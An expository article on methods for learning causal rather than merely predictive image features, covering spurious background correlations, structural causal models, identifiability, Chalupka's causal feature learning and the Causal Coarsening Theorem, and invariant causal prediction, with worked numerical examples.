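# Learning causal rather than merely predictive features from observational image data: approaches and assumptions

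## What separates a causal feature of an image from a predictive one?

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and predicts a target, such as the animal in a photograph or the disease behind a scan. Engineers usually train it by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusting it until its average error on labelled examples is small. A classifier trained this way will use any predictive feature, meaning any function of the image that carries information about the target in the training data. A predictive feature is also causal if intervening to change its value would change the distribution of the target. The other predictive features are spurious. Some are effects of the target, and others share a cause with it.

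*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. In a collection of photographs, most cows stand on green pasture and most camels stand in desert. A neural network trained on these photographs fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it has learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a similar failure in a commercial tagging service. The service tagged a cow in an alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five tags for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

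### Why minimising error favours the background

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose half the pictures show cows and half show camels, with 85% of the cows on grass and 85% of the camels on sand. Suppose also that the network identifies the animal's shape correctly in 80% of pictures, regardless of the ground. Classifying by ground alone is then right 85% of the time, compared with 80% for shape alone. When the two disagree, the ground outweighs the shape under Bayes' rule. For a cow-like shape on sand, the shape gives odds of 4 to 1 for a cow and the sand gives odds of 17 to 3 against, so the probability of a cow is 41%.

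Better shape recognition weakens this effect without removing it. When shape recognition is 95% accurate, the shape alone determines which label is more likely, but the probability of "cow" for a cow-shaped animal is still 99% on grass and 77% on sand. The usual training losses score probabilities, so the ground keeps helping unless the shape identifies the animal with certainty. In a country where 10% of cows stand on grass and 10% of camels on sand, the ground rule is right in only 10% of pictures, while the shape rule is as accurate as before.

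A large network can fit its training examples in many ways, and Arjovsky and colleagues point out that training tends towards the simplest. This also favours merely predictive features over causal ones when the predictive features are simpler, as when a large green texture is easier to detect than the outline of a cow.

Beery and colleagues measured how much a classifier's error rises at new sites, using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras in the wild triggered by heat or motion. They trained the classifier on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. Its error was 19% on other pictures from those sites and 41% at nine new sites in the same region. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered the errors to 8% and 20%, so the relative gap widened slightly. Scenery outside the box therefore cannot fully explain the gap. Lighting, viewpoint and camera type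 also vary between sites, and cropping does not remove those differences.

Those results are from 2018, but the problem persists. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for UK mammals, warns that camera-trap models still tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals, and that the detector's high scores do not establish how well it would work at a new site. Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, learn from far more varied data. Even so, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) identifies the co-occurrence of objects and backgrounds as an important reason these models report objects that are not in the picture. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) provides a benchmark for such errors outside the artificial datasets that earlier work relied on. However, a fall in accuracy is weak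 evidence that a model relies on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tests 18 variants of the image-and-caption model CLIP, notes that the same fall can come from confusing two similar classes.

### Causal models, interventions and environments

To say precisely what is wrong with the ground rule, one needs a description of how the pictures came about. A structural causal model is a set of equations, each of which gives one variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. For the cows and camels it might read:

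- climate := noise
- animal := f(climate, noise)
- ground := g(climate, noise)
- image := m(animal, ground, noise)

Each equation, or the conditional distribution it defines, is a mechanism. An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms. Leading every animal onto a beach replaces the third equation with "ground := sand". This intervention is perfect, because the ground no longer depends on its cause, the climate. Irrigation that makes grass more likely in dry places, but still less likely than in wet ones, is a soft intervention, because it changes the mechanism while the ground still depends on the climate.

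Climate is a confounder here, a common cause of both the animal and the ground, and it is hidden if the model omits it. Suppose wet and dry climates are equally common. In wet places 90% of the animals are cows and 90% of the ground is grass, and in dry places both figures are 10%. Then 82% of the animals standing on grass are cows. But if somebody sowed grass everywhere, only 50% of the animals on grass would be cows, the same as in the whole population, because sowing grass does not change which animals are there. In symbols, P(cow | grass) = 0.82 and P(cow | do(grass)) = 0.5, where "do" marks an intervention. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction with umbrellas in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. Open umbrellas suggest rain, but closing them does not stop it. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the link in their example to selection bias, meaning that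 it arose from which pictures people took, though selection and climate could produce identical collections of images.

The same comparison applies to a whole image I and a target T. If h stands for the hidden confounders, then

P(T | I) = Σₕ P(T | I, h) P(h | I)

P(T | do(I)) = Σₕ P(T | I, h) P(h)

The two lines differ only in the weight on h. A camera image is evidence about the conditions in which it was taken, but an image that an experimenter has edited or picked at random is not. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) uses the example of a barometer, whose needle predicts the weather well, though moving it by hand does not change the weather. Seeing the needle may still cause somebody to pack an umbrella, so the needle is a spurious feature when the target is the weather and a causal feature when the target is that person's behavior.

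Researchers who work with images can rarely run the experiment that P(T | do(I)) describes, so many of them use environments instead, which are datasets each collected under one set of conditions and labelled accordingly. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, against 90% from another. The difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is not fixed, and pooling the two datasets hides it. In MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits, the makers shuffled together digits from different writers and so discarded the information about what stays stable from writer to writer. Schölkopf and colleagues place data from several environments between observation and experiment, because the conditions changed as they would under an intervention, although nobody intervened on purpose.

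Treating a change of environment as an intervention requires modularity, the assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Moving a herd to the beach must not change the equations for the animal and the image. If the photographers in the second country also use different cameras, two mechanisms have changed, and comparing the two countries no longer isolates the effect of the ground.

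It is also difficult to say what counts as an intervention. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate this with a dialogue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not change the distribution of A. Omar does something that sets B to 5, and A changes. Sofia answers that Omar must have intervened on A as well, and she accepts only a later attempt that agrees with her prediction. By that standard, every model that fits the observational data passes every test. The researchers prove that any rule for matching actions to interventions is circular in this way if it meets four attractive conditions. In practice, somebody has to decide before seeing the results that leading cows onto sand counts as an intervention on the ground and on nothing else.

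### Why the pixels are not the causal variables

The equations above are about climates and animals, and the pixels appear only as a block at the end. Arjovsky and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that causation runs between the real things in front of the camera, not between pixels. A single pixel also has no constant meaning, since it may belong to grass in one picture and to a cow's flank in the next. For this reason, Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, regard interventions on individual pixels as meaningless outside toy problems. One simple change in the world can also alter pixels across the whole picture. In the lecture *Causal Representation Learning*, Magliacane (2026) gives the example of moving a robot's finger, which changes one causal variable and a scattered set of pixels.

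Chalupka and colleagues say that pixels constitute the features of an image, as atoms constitute a table. Pixels don't cause those features, because it must be possible to manipulate a cause and its effect somewhat independently, and nobody can add a horizontal line to a picture without changing any pixels.

The better candidates are latent variables, the unobserved quantities that generate the image, such as the animal's position or the lighting. An unknown function, called the mixing function, maps these variables to pixels. The variables can be recovered from images only if they are identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions determine them up to a stated ambiguity.

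Moran and Aragam show how identifiability can fail in a simple linear model. Suppose two latent variables, z₁ for the animal's size and z₂ for the brightness of the light, are independent and standard normal. Then the mixtures u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. A second mixing function that converts u back to z and then generates the image from z as before produces exactly the same distribution of images, so collecting more images can't help us determine which pair is the real one.

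Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) state in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that it is impossible to learn causal variables and their causal model from raw pixels using observational data alone. Researchers can get around this by restricting the form of the model or obtaining richer data, for instance from several environments. Even then, some ambiguity usually remains. Magliacane describes typical results as recovering the variables up to their order and a separate rescaling or bending of each one. This ambiguity is harmless for most purposes, since it amounts to not knowing the variables' names and units.

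### Three meanings of "causal feature"

Researchers use the phrase "causal feature" for three different things, and the grass in a cow photograph has a different status under each.

Chalupka and colleagues call a feature of an image causal if editing it changes the distribution of a viewer's response, where the viewer may be a person, an animal, a neuron or a robot. They assume that the response comes after the image and does not appear in it, which rules out the response causing the image. If a tired annotator calls a blurred shape a cow because of the grass around it, grass is a causal feature for that annotator's answer. Causal feature learning looks for such features by grouping images according to the effect that showing them has on the response.

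Other researchers define causal features as the direct causes of the label, meaning the variables on the right-hand side of the equation that determines the label. If the label comes from a farmer's register of animals, the grass in the photograph is not one of these causes. Invariant prediction is meant to find them by keeping the features whose relation to the label is stable across environments.

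Taken literally, this second usage would exclude a cow's outline from its causal features, because the outline is an effect of being a cow. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016) separates features that cause an object's presence in a scene from "anticausal" features, which the object's presence causes, and suggests that many anticausal features are parts of the object itself. In an example from *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), a road causes the presence of a car, and the car causes a shadow on a sunny day. A classifier restricted to direct causes would keep the road and discard both the shadow and the car's wheels. The wheels are spurious by the definition used here because they are an effect of the target, but few people would want a car detector to ignore them.

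In the remaining usage, the causal variables are the latent variables behind the image, and none of them is singled out as the label. Causal representation learning tries to recover these variables. Magliacane divides the work into two tasks, finding the variables and finding the causal graph that connects them. In her example, the variables are the positions of three robot fingers and three boxes. In the cow photograph, this approach would treat the ground as a variable to recover, just like the cow.

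### Does the image cause the label, or the label the image?

Whether the cow's outline is a cause or an effect of the label depends on what the label is, and researchers have disagreed about the usual case. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) classify handwritten digit recognition as anticausal, meaning that it predicts a cause from its effect. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention moves the hand, which produces the image. Arjovsky and colleagues close their paper with a dialogue in which a student takes the opposite view. The student argues that in most supervised learning, human annotators produce the labels by looking at the pixels, so the image causes the label.

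Much of this disagreement comes from using the word "label" for two variables. The writer's intention comes before the image and the annotator's mark comes after it, so both accounts can be true of the same digit. The causal direction in a dataset depends on which of the two it records. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives a practical test: would the label have been different if somebody had digitally edited the image beforehand? A radiologist who traces a tumour on a brain scan would have traced a different outline on an edited scan, so the image causes the label. A biopsy result would have stayed the same. Skin-cancer screening has both kinds of label for the same type of picture, since a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" is based on the image and the later laboratory diagnosis is not.

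Whether the image X causes the label Y or the label causes the image determines what should remain stable when conditions change. If the image causes the label, P(Y | X) is the mechanism, and under modularity it stays the same when the mix of images changes. If the label causes the image, the stable part is P(X | Y), and P(Y | X), which a classifier estimates, changes whenever the labels become more or less common. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. In a study where half the patients are ill, a shadow means a 90% chance of disease. In a population where 1% are ill, the same shadow means a chance of about 8%, even though the disease and the X-ray machine are unchanged. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommended in 2012 that one model P(X | Y) first in such cases and then apply Bayes' rule with the new label frequencies.

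Castro and colleagues sort the changes that occur in medical imaging along these lines:

| Direction | What changes | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image causes label | The population | Older patients | The relation from image to label still holds, if training covered such patients |
| Image causes label | The annotation | A new grading scale | The relation changes, and someone may have to relabel the data |
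| Label causes image | The prevalence | More healthy patients | The relation changes, but known frequencies allow a correction |
| Label causes image | The manifestation | The disease alters anatomy differently | No correction without strong assumptions |
| Either | The acquisition | A different scanner | The same anatomy gives different pixels |

A classifier can rely on the background of an image even when P(Y | X) is stable. People who label photographs call a cow a cow on both grass and sand, so the relation between the full image and the label is the same in both places, but the relation between the background and the label changes. A network that saw few cows on beaches may have learned little besides the background. In the dialogue, the two students conclude that ERM has a good chance of working with human annotations, then list conditions under which it could still fail, including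 too little data and environments whose images do not overlap.

Some researchers hold that neither the image nor the label causes the other. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) treats both as products of the same latent factors. Breaking a camera sensor spoils the image without changing the label, and a labelling mistake doesn't affect the image. Diagnosis from brain scans has a related structure in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020), where the disease changes the brain and therefore the pixels, and age is a confounder. Radiology reports are harder to classify because, as Castro and colleagues observe, the radiologist may have used blood tests as well as the image.

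*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) generalises the common-cause view into an "Agnostic Hypothesis" that hidden variables always cause both image and label. One of its arguments is that changing the image changes the label and vice versa, so something else must cause both. This is unconvincing, because editing a label in a dataset does not change the photograph. The paper also reports that experiments in semi-supervised learning, where unlabelled images supplement labelled ones, support the view that labels cause images. If images caused labels, extra images should provide no information about P(Y | X). But Castro and colleagues note that unlabelled data can help stabilise an imperfect model even in that case, so an improvement does not establish the direction of causation.

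The hypothesis is more useful for showing when the direction makes little difference. If the hidden causes can be recovered almost completely from an image, predicting from the image is nearly as stable as predicting from the causes themselves. For example, the animal in a sharp photograph is usually clear regardless of the country where the photograph was taken. But a faint shadow on an X-ray is compatible with several diseases, and how likely each one is depends on the patient population.

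## How can the cause of a response be found among pixels?

Causal feature learning applies when the target is a response to an image, such as the firing of a neuron or a person's answer to a question. *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (Chalupka, 2017) describes how a neuroscientist would normally look for the cause of such a response. The scientist notices that a neuron responds more to pictures with people in them, guesses at the reason, and tests pictures with different poses and partly hidden figures until the evidence points to female faces. Causal feature learning automates the guessing and considers every function of the pixels, not just a list of candidate features.

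Chalupka and colleagues start from a model in which hidden variables H, such as the objects in a scene, generate an image I. The response T depends on the image and possibly on some of the same hidden variables, which are then confounders:

P(T, I) = Σₕ P(T | I, h) P(I | h) P(h)

The model assumes that the response comes after the image and does not appear in it. It also requires every variable to have finitely many values, which is true of digital images. Finally, it assumes modularity, meaning that an experimenter can replace one image with another without changing the hidden variables or how the response depends on them.

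### Sorting images by prediction and by effect

The running example of Chalupka and colleagues uses small black-and-white images that may contain bars. In a version with simpler numbers than theirs, a fair coin H₁ decides whether the image contains a vertical bar, which is a full column of black pixels. Another fair coin H₂ decides whether it contains a horizontal bar, a full row. A neuron then fires (T = 1) with probability

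P(T = 1) = 0.1 + 0.5 × [horizontal bar] + 0.3 × H₁

where the bracket is 1 if the image has a horizontal bar and 0 if not. The neuron does not react to vertical bars. H₁ might stand for a nearby tree that the animal can also smell. But as long as nobody tampers with the images, a vertical bar appears exactly when H₁ = 1, so it predicts firing.

| Bars in the image | Chance of firing when the image occurs naturally | Chance of firing when an experimenter shows it |
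|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Vertical only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal only | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.75 |

In the last column, H₁ remains a fair coin whatever the image contains, so it adds 0.15 on average.

The observational partition puts two images i and j in the same class if P(T | i) = P(T | j), which gives four classes in this example. The causal partition puts them in the same class if P(T | do(i)) = P(T | do(j)), which gives two classes. Chalupka and colleagues define the visual cause C as the variable that records an image's causal class, here the presence of a horizontal bar. They define the spurious correlate S as the variable that distinguishes the observational classes inside each causal class, here the presence of a vertical bar.

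Together, C and S contain everything in the image that helps predict the response, so P(T | I) = P(T | C, S). Chalupka and colleagues prove that no other variable with this property has lower entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to record a variable. The four classes in the example are equally common, so the minimum is two bits.

Intervening on C means replacing the image with one that has a different value of C but the same value of S. This is not always possible, because the two variables can depend on the same pixels. For instance, if C were the average brightness of the image and S the presence of some shape, adding the shape might also change the brightness.

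S does not always account for all of the confounding. Suppose an image can only be entirely white or entirely black, and a fair coin H makes it white 90% of the time on heads and 10% on tails. The neuron's chance of firing is 0.1, plus 0.5 if the image is white and 0.3 if the coin lands heads. The neuron then fires for 87% of naturally occurring white images and 13% of black ones, compared with 75% and 25% when an experimenter chooses the image. Both partitions have the same two classes, so S has nothing left to distinguish. Whiteness does cause firing here, but its observed association with firing exaggerates its effect, so finding the right causal feature is a separate task from measuring the strength of its effect.

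### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In the table, each observational class lies entirely inside one causal class, so merging observational classes is enough to produce the causal partition. This makes the causal partition a coarsening of the observational one. The Causal Coarsening Theorem states that this holds for almost all joint distributions of T, H and I that share a given causal partition and a given confounding partition, which groups images by P(I | H). The exceptions form a set of Lebesgue measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume among these distributions.

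The proof treats the probabilities P(h), P(I | h) and P(T | I, h) as the coordinates of a point in a large space. Take two images i and j that have different causal effects. They violate the theorem's pattern only if P(T | i) = P(T | j), and clearing the denominators turns this condition into a polynomial equation:

P(j) Σₕ P(T | i, h) P(i | h) P(h) = P(i) Σₕ P(T | j, h) P(j | h) P(h)

Unless a polynomial equation holds everywhere, its set of solutions has zero volume, just as a curve on paper has zero area. There are finitely many images and so finitely many pairs, and the union of finitely many sets of zero volume also has zero volume.

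In the bar example, let the horizontal bar add b to the chance of firing and H₁ add c. The chance is then 0.1 + b for images with only a horizontal bar and 0.1 + c for images with only a vertical bar. These are equal only if b = c, which is a line through the square of possible values of b and c.

Now suppose b and c are both 0.4. Images with only a vertical bar or only a horizontal bar all have an observed chance of firing of 0.5, so they form one observational class. But showing an image with only a vertical bar produces firing 30% of the time, compared with 70% for one with only a horizontal bar. The observational class therefore contains images from two classes of the causal partition, a case that the words "almost all" in the theorem exclude.

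Chalupka proves the theorem by first varying only the probabilities of the hidden causes and then integrating over the other coordinates. In the bar example, breaking the tie requires changing b or c. Varying the coin's odds would not break it, because a vertical bar reveals H₁ with certainty whatever the odds are.

Chalupka and colleagues come close to this exception when they describe the two bars as equally strongly correlated with the response. With fair coins, the correlations would be exactly equal only if P(T | I) were the same for images with only a horizontal bar and images with only a vertical bar. With the probabilities they use, however, the neuron fires for two thirds of the images with only a horizontal bar and one third of those with only a vertical bar, so the correlations differ.

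Chalupka credits Jiji Zhang with pointing out an error in an earlier version of the theorem, which held the observational partition fixed instead of the causal and confounding partitions. Two images with the same P(T | I) may have identical effects and identical links to the hidden variables, or their effects and links may differ in ways that happen to cancel out. Both possibilities have zero volume among all distributions, so an argument from volume cannot favor identical effects. The corrected theorem therefore assumes, rather than shows, that groups of images with identical effects exist, and describes how they relate to the observational classes.

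Volume may also be a poor guide to what is likely. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) notes that the result matters only to someone who accepts Lebesgue measure as the distribution over possible distributions. An engineer who gives two sensors equal weight creates an exact tie on purpose. Near-ties are a more common problem. If b is 0.41 and c is 0.39, the theorem's condition is satisfied, but the values for the two groups of one-bar images are 0.51 and 0.49. That difference reaches two standard errors only with about 5,000 observations in each group.

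### Why some experiments are still necessary

The theorem does not tell us which observational classes to merge. The four observed chances in the table are compatible with several different mechanisms:

- The neuron reacts to horizontal bars and to H₁, as described above. There are two causal classes, with chances of 0.25 and 0.75.
- The neuron reacts to both bars, and neither coin affects it in any other way. There are four causal classes, identical to the observational ones.
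- The neuron ignores the image, and the two coins affect it directly. There is one causal class, with a chance of 0.5.

All three give the same distribution of images and responses, so no amount of observational data can tell them apart. Four classes can be merged in fifteen ways, counting the options of merging all of them or none. The theorem allows all fifteen but rules out splitting a class. One image can therefore stand for its whole class, which reduces the number of experiments needed.

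Chalupka and colleagues turn this into an algorithm:

1. Estimate P(T | I) from observational data and sort the images into observational classes.
2. Choose one image from each class, show it repeatedly, and estimate P(T | do(I)) from the responses.
3. Give every other image in the class the same causal value.
4. Train a neural network to predict these causal values from the pixels.

A 10 by 10 grid of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, but the experiments in the bar example need only four of them. Showing each one 400 times would give an estimate of the chance of firing with a standard error of about two percentage points. A network trained on the original responses would have learned to use both bars, whereas one trained on the relabelled images learns to ignore the vertical bar.

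The first step, estimating P(T | I), is difficult because a natural image usually occurs only once, with one response. The estimate therefore has to come from similar images, which works only if similar images tend to have similar probabilities.

The experiments must also be run under the usual mix of hidden conditions. In a laboratory with no trees, H₁ is always 0 and the measured chances would be 0.1 and 0.6. The grouping would still be right, because the effects of the bar and the tree add up. But if the neuron reacted to horizontal bars only when a tree was nearby, experiments in that laboratory would reveal no visual cause.

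An exact tie would mislead the algorithm without any warning. With b = c = 0.4, the algorithm tests only one image from the class at 0.5. If that image has a horizontal bar, the experiment gives 0.7, and the algorithm assigns this value to every image with only a vertical bar as well. The network would then learn that either bar makes the neuron fire. If the chosen image has a vertical bar, the network would learn that firing becomes more likely only when both bars are present. Testing several images from each class would reveal the problem but would require more experiments.

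### Editing an image to change the response

Once the algorithm has learned C, one can ask for the smallest edit that would change the response. Chalupka and colleagues call the rule that supplies it the manipulator function. Given an image i and a desired causal class k, it returns the closest image in that class:

M(i, k) = argmin d(i, j) over all images j with C(j) = k

Here d is some measure of distance between images. Their experiments use the ordinary Euclidean distance between pixel values.

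Turning one pixel of a horizontal bar white removes the bar, because a horizontal bar has to fill a complete row. Adding a bar to a blank 10-by-10 image requires changing ten pixels. Choosing the closest image is only a rough way to leave the spurious correlate unchanged. If a horizontal and a vertical bar cross, whitening the pixel where they meet is as small an edit as whitening any other, but it removes both bars.

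The manipulator is also a demanding test of the network. Even if the network classifies natural images correctly, a search for the smallest effective edit tends to find unfamiliar images that it gets wrong. Chalupka and colleagues compare these to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. To correct such errors, each round of their procedure edits a random set of images to reach a different causal class, balancing the size of each edit against the network's prediction. The experimenter then shows the edited images to the real system, records the true causal values, and adds the images with these values to the training set.

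In the grating experiment, the images contained at most one horizontal bar and one vertical bar, plus random noise in about 3% of the pixels. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units. After training on the relabelled observational data alone, almost 40% of its edits failed to change the response as intended. After 20 rounds, about 6% failed. The edits also changed irrelevant pixels less than before, and the manipulator added or removed horizontal bars while ignoring vertical ones.

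These results support the method's central claim in a case where the researchers knew the answer. They also show that one experiment per observational class was not enough to produce a reliable manipulator, even for images this simple. The manipulator improved through repeated experiments on edited images.

The other experiment used handwritten digits from MNIST and human judges. For each digit, the response was whether a person recognised that digit in the image. Ten networks, one per digit, edited 1,000 images each. Each network either turned its own digit into something else or turned other digits into its own. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then typed in the digit they saw, or a question mark. In each round, 200 workers judged 250 images each, so every image received five judgements. The majority answer became the image's new label.

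The error fell from round to round here too, but the edits grew because changing what a person sees requires adding or removing whole strokes. The experiment did not test whether the method can separate causes from spurious features. As Chalupka and colleagues point out, people had already labelled the MNIST images by looking at them, so the labels are effectively experimental data.

### When the effect also has to be discovered

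A neuron either fires or doesn't, but many responses are as complicated as the images. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) extends the method to a detailed response J, such as a recording of many neurons. It groups images that produce the same distribution of responses, and it groups two responses j₁ and j₂ if P(j₁ | do(i)) = P(j₂ | do(i)) for every image i. The resulting classes are macro-variables, which summarise many detailed measurements as temperature summarises the motion of molecules.

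They tested this on a simulated population of 100 neurons. A horizontal bar made half the neurons fire together in a pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same half fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other half did not respond to the images and developed their own rhythm half the time. The researchers shuffled the order of the neurons, which made the patterns almost impossible to see by eye.

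The algorithm used 10,000 images and the corresponding recordings to estimate how likely each recording was after each image. It then clustered images with similar effects and recordings with similar causes. It found four types of image (no bar, either bar alone, or both) and four types of response (no pattern, either pattern alone, or both). Clustering the recordings by their appearance would have divided each type of response in two, according to the irrelevant rhythm. But all the data were experimental and the simulation had no confounding, so this did not test learning from observations. The paper's extension of the coarsening theorem holds the observational partitions fixed, so it needs the same correction as the original.

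The four types of image can be simplified further. To describe the cause of the pulse alone, it is enough to say whether the image contains a horizontal bar. A vertical bar does not qualify as a cause of the pulse because its effect is ambiguous. An image with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0.8 if it also has a horizontal bar and never if it doesn't. Chalupka gives a similar example from medicine. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, one of which raises the risk of heart disease while the other lowers it, so reducing the total has no definite effect on the risk. Chalupka and colleagues note that almost no system can be simplified in this way by chance. A simplification, when it exists, is a sign of separate physical mechanisms.

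The best-known application is to climate data. Climate scientists identify El Niño, a warming of the Pacific, when the sea surface in a particular region is more than 0.5°C above normal. La Niña is the corresponding cooling. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016) applies the method to 13,140 pairs of maps showing east–west wind and sea surface temperature along the equator. Each map is a grid of 9 by 55 values. Both phenomena emerge as states of the temperature variable. Chalupka reports that westerly winds occurred with El Niño and easterly winds with La Niña, which agrees with current climate science if one interprets the relation causally.

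The data do not require that interpretation. Nobody can set the winds over the Pacific, so the algorithm stopped at the observational partition. Warm water also affects the winds above it, but the model only allows wind to influence water. Chalupka lists systems with such feedback as an open problem. The result is good evidence that the method can find categories experts consider meaningful, but it does not establish what causes what.

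*Encoding Causal Macrovariables* presents a later algorithm that is meant to work without experiments. It looks for compact summaries that preserve what one set of measurements reveals about another, and it recovers two variables that match the two known variations of El Niño. To study the causal relations between its variables, it replaces experiments with additive noise models, which assume that an effect equals some function of its cause plus independent noise.

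### How similar do two effects have to be?

The definition of a causal class requires exactly equal effects, and Kinney and Watson argue that this requirement produces the wrong groups. They use an invented table of how smoking habits affect the age at which people die. Its last column gives the sum of the values a particular person would place on each outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability.

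| Habit | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1,772 |
| Other brands | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1,729 |
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1,947 |

Causal feature learning can produce categories that are wrong for most purposes. It separates Marlboro smokers from other smokers because their outcome probabilities differ by at most 0.004, and it merges dying before 50 with dying after 90 because the two outcomes are equally likely under every habit.

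Kinney and Watson propose grouping causes and effects by their value to an agent. Two effects fall in the same class if the agent is indifferent between them whatever the cause, so early and late death stay separate. Causes are grouped by whether they maximise expected utility, which puts all smokers in one class. When Kinney and Watson applied this to the climate data for an imaginary agent who strongly prefers a sea temperature of 26°C, the only distinct wind pattern left was an extreme form of the westerly one associated with El Niño.

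Kinney and Watson's rule for causes discards a lot of information because it never produces more than two classes, the best options and everything else. A habit that killed everyone before 50 would fall in the same class as Marlboro, though an agent who cannot choose the best option would want to know the difference. Kinney and Watson anticipate another objection, that the algorithm merely reflects the agent's interests, and reply that scientific discovery always depends on goals. Chalupka partly agrees, since he regards macro-variables as specific to a task, but for him the task determines which cause and effect to study. The wind patterns that matter for sea temperature may differ from those that matter for average income in the United States, regardless of what temperature anyone wants.

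The complaint about cigarette brands can also be answered without utilities, by allowing small differences within a class, as Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) do in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*. They warn that if every detailed state has a different effect, the exact partition is trivial, with each state in its own class. They prove that there are always approximate partitions in which the average over any large enough part of a class is close to the average over the whole class, though individual states may be exceptions. Their theorem concerns observed conditional probabilities, so experiments are still needed.

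Huang and colleagues also extend the coarsening theorem to continuous outcomes by dividing them into intervals and comparing the probability of each interval. Two states count as equivalent even if their effects differ within an interval, so the choice of intervals partly determines the classes. They applied the method to tables of social data, including records from National Supported Work, an American employment programme, and found that it reliably reduced the number of variables and revealed differences in effects between groups.

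This difficulty is likely to be worse with photographs. If every picture of a face makes a neuron fire with a slightly different probability, each picture is its own observational class, and the algorithm would need an experiment for every one. The number of experiments it saves then depends on how large a difference in probability the researcher ignores.

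## How can comparing environments reveal stable features?

Causal feature learning requires experiments in which someone shows chosen images and records the responses. Invariant prediction instead compares environments. If conditions change between environments but the mechanism that produces the target does not, the target's direct causes predict it equally well in every environment, while other features may predict it well in one and badly in another. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this observation into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*.

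### Testing every set of variables

ICP works on a table of measured variables, such as the activity of several thousand genes. One variable is the target Y, and the others, X₁ to Xₚ, are its possible causes. In the linear version, Peters and colleagues assume that in every environment e

Yᵉ = μ + γ₁X₁ᵉ + … + γₚXₚᵉ + εᵉ

The coefficients γ are the same in every environment and are nonzero only for variables in a set S*. The noise ε is independent of the variables in S* and has the same distribution in every environment. The distribution of the X variables may change in any way between environments. The direct causes of Y meet these conditions if the environments arise from interventions on variables other than Y, even if it is unknown which variables the interventions changed.

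The procedure has three steps:

1. Regress Y on a set S of the variables, and test at a significance level α, such as 5%, whether the coefficients and the variance of the errors are the same in every environment.
2. Do this for every possible set, including the empty one, and keep the sets that pass.
3. Report only the variables that belong to all the sets kept.

With probability at least 1 − α, every reported variable belongs to S*. This is because S* is one of the sets tested, and a valid test keeps it with probability at least 1 − α. If S* is kept, a variable outside it cannot belong to every kept set, so it is not reported. No correction for the number of tests is needed, because a false report can occur only if the test rejects S*.

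ICP can satisfy this guarantee without finding any causes. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and ICP reports no causes. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that ICP similarly reports few or no causes when the environments have little relevant variation, because many sets pass and few variables belong to all of them.

Peters and colleagues tested ICP on simulated data from 100 scenarios. It kept false reports within the intended 5%, while the error rates of all the other methods reached 40% or more. They also applied ICP to yeast, using the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. ICP reported eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check against deletions left out of the analysis. Six were correct, compared with a success rate of 9.2% for random guessing, and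 no competing method got more than two of its top eight right. ICP's success rate fell when the researchers accepted models that fitted less well, with 9 of 21 reported pairs correct.

Patel (2026) shows in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that, when the environments are diverse enough, the stable sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of Y and none of its direct or indirect effects. Adding an irrelevant variable to the direct causes leaves the prediction stable, so stability alone does not identify the causes. The causes are the smallest stable set, which is why ICP selects the variables that all the stable sets share.

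The environments must differ enough that the prediction becomes unstable if a direct cause of Y is left out or an effect of Y is included. Peters and colleagues prove that invariant causal prediction (ICP) can find all the direct causes in a linear Gaussian model if there is a separate intervention on each variable other than Y. For some causal graphs, a single intervention can be enough if it acts on the right variable. Intervening on an effect of Y, for example, only rules out that effect.

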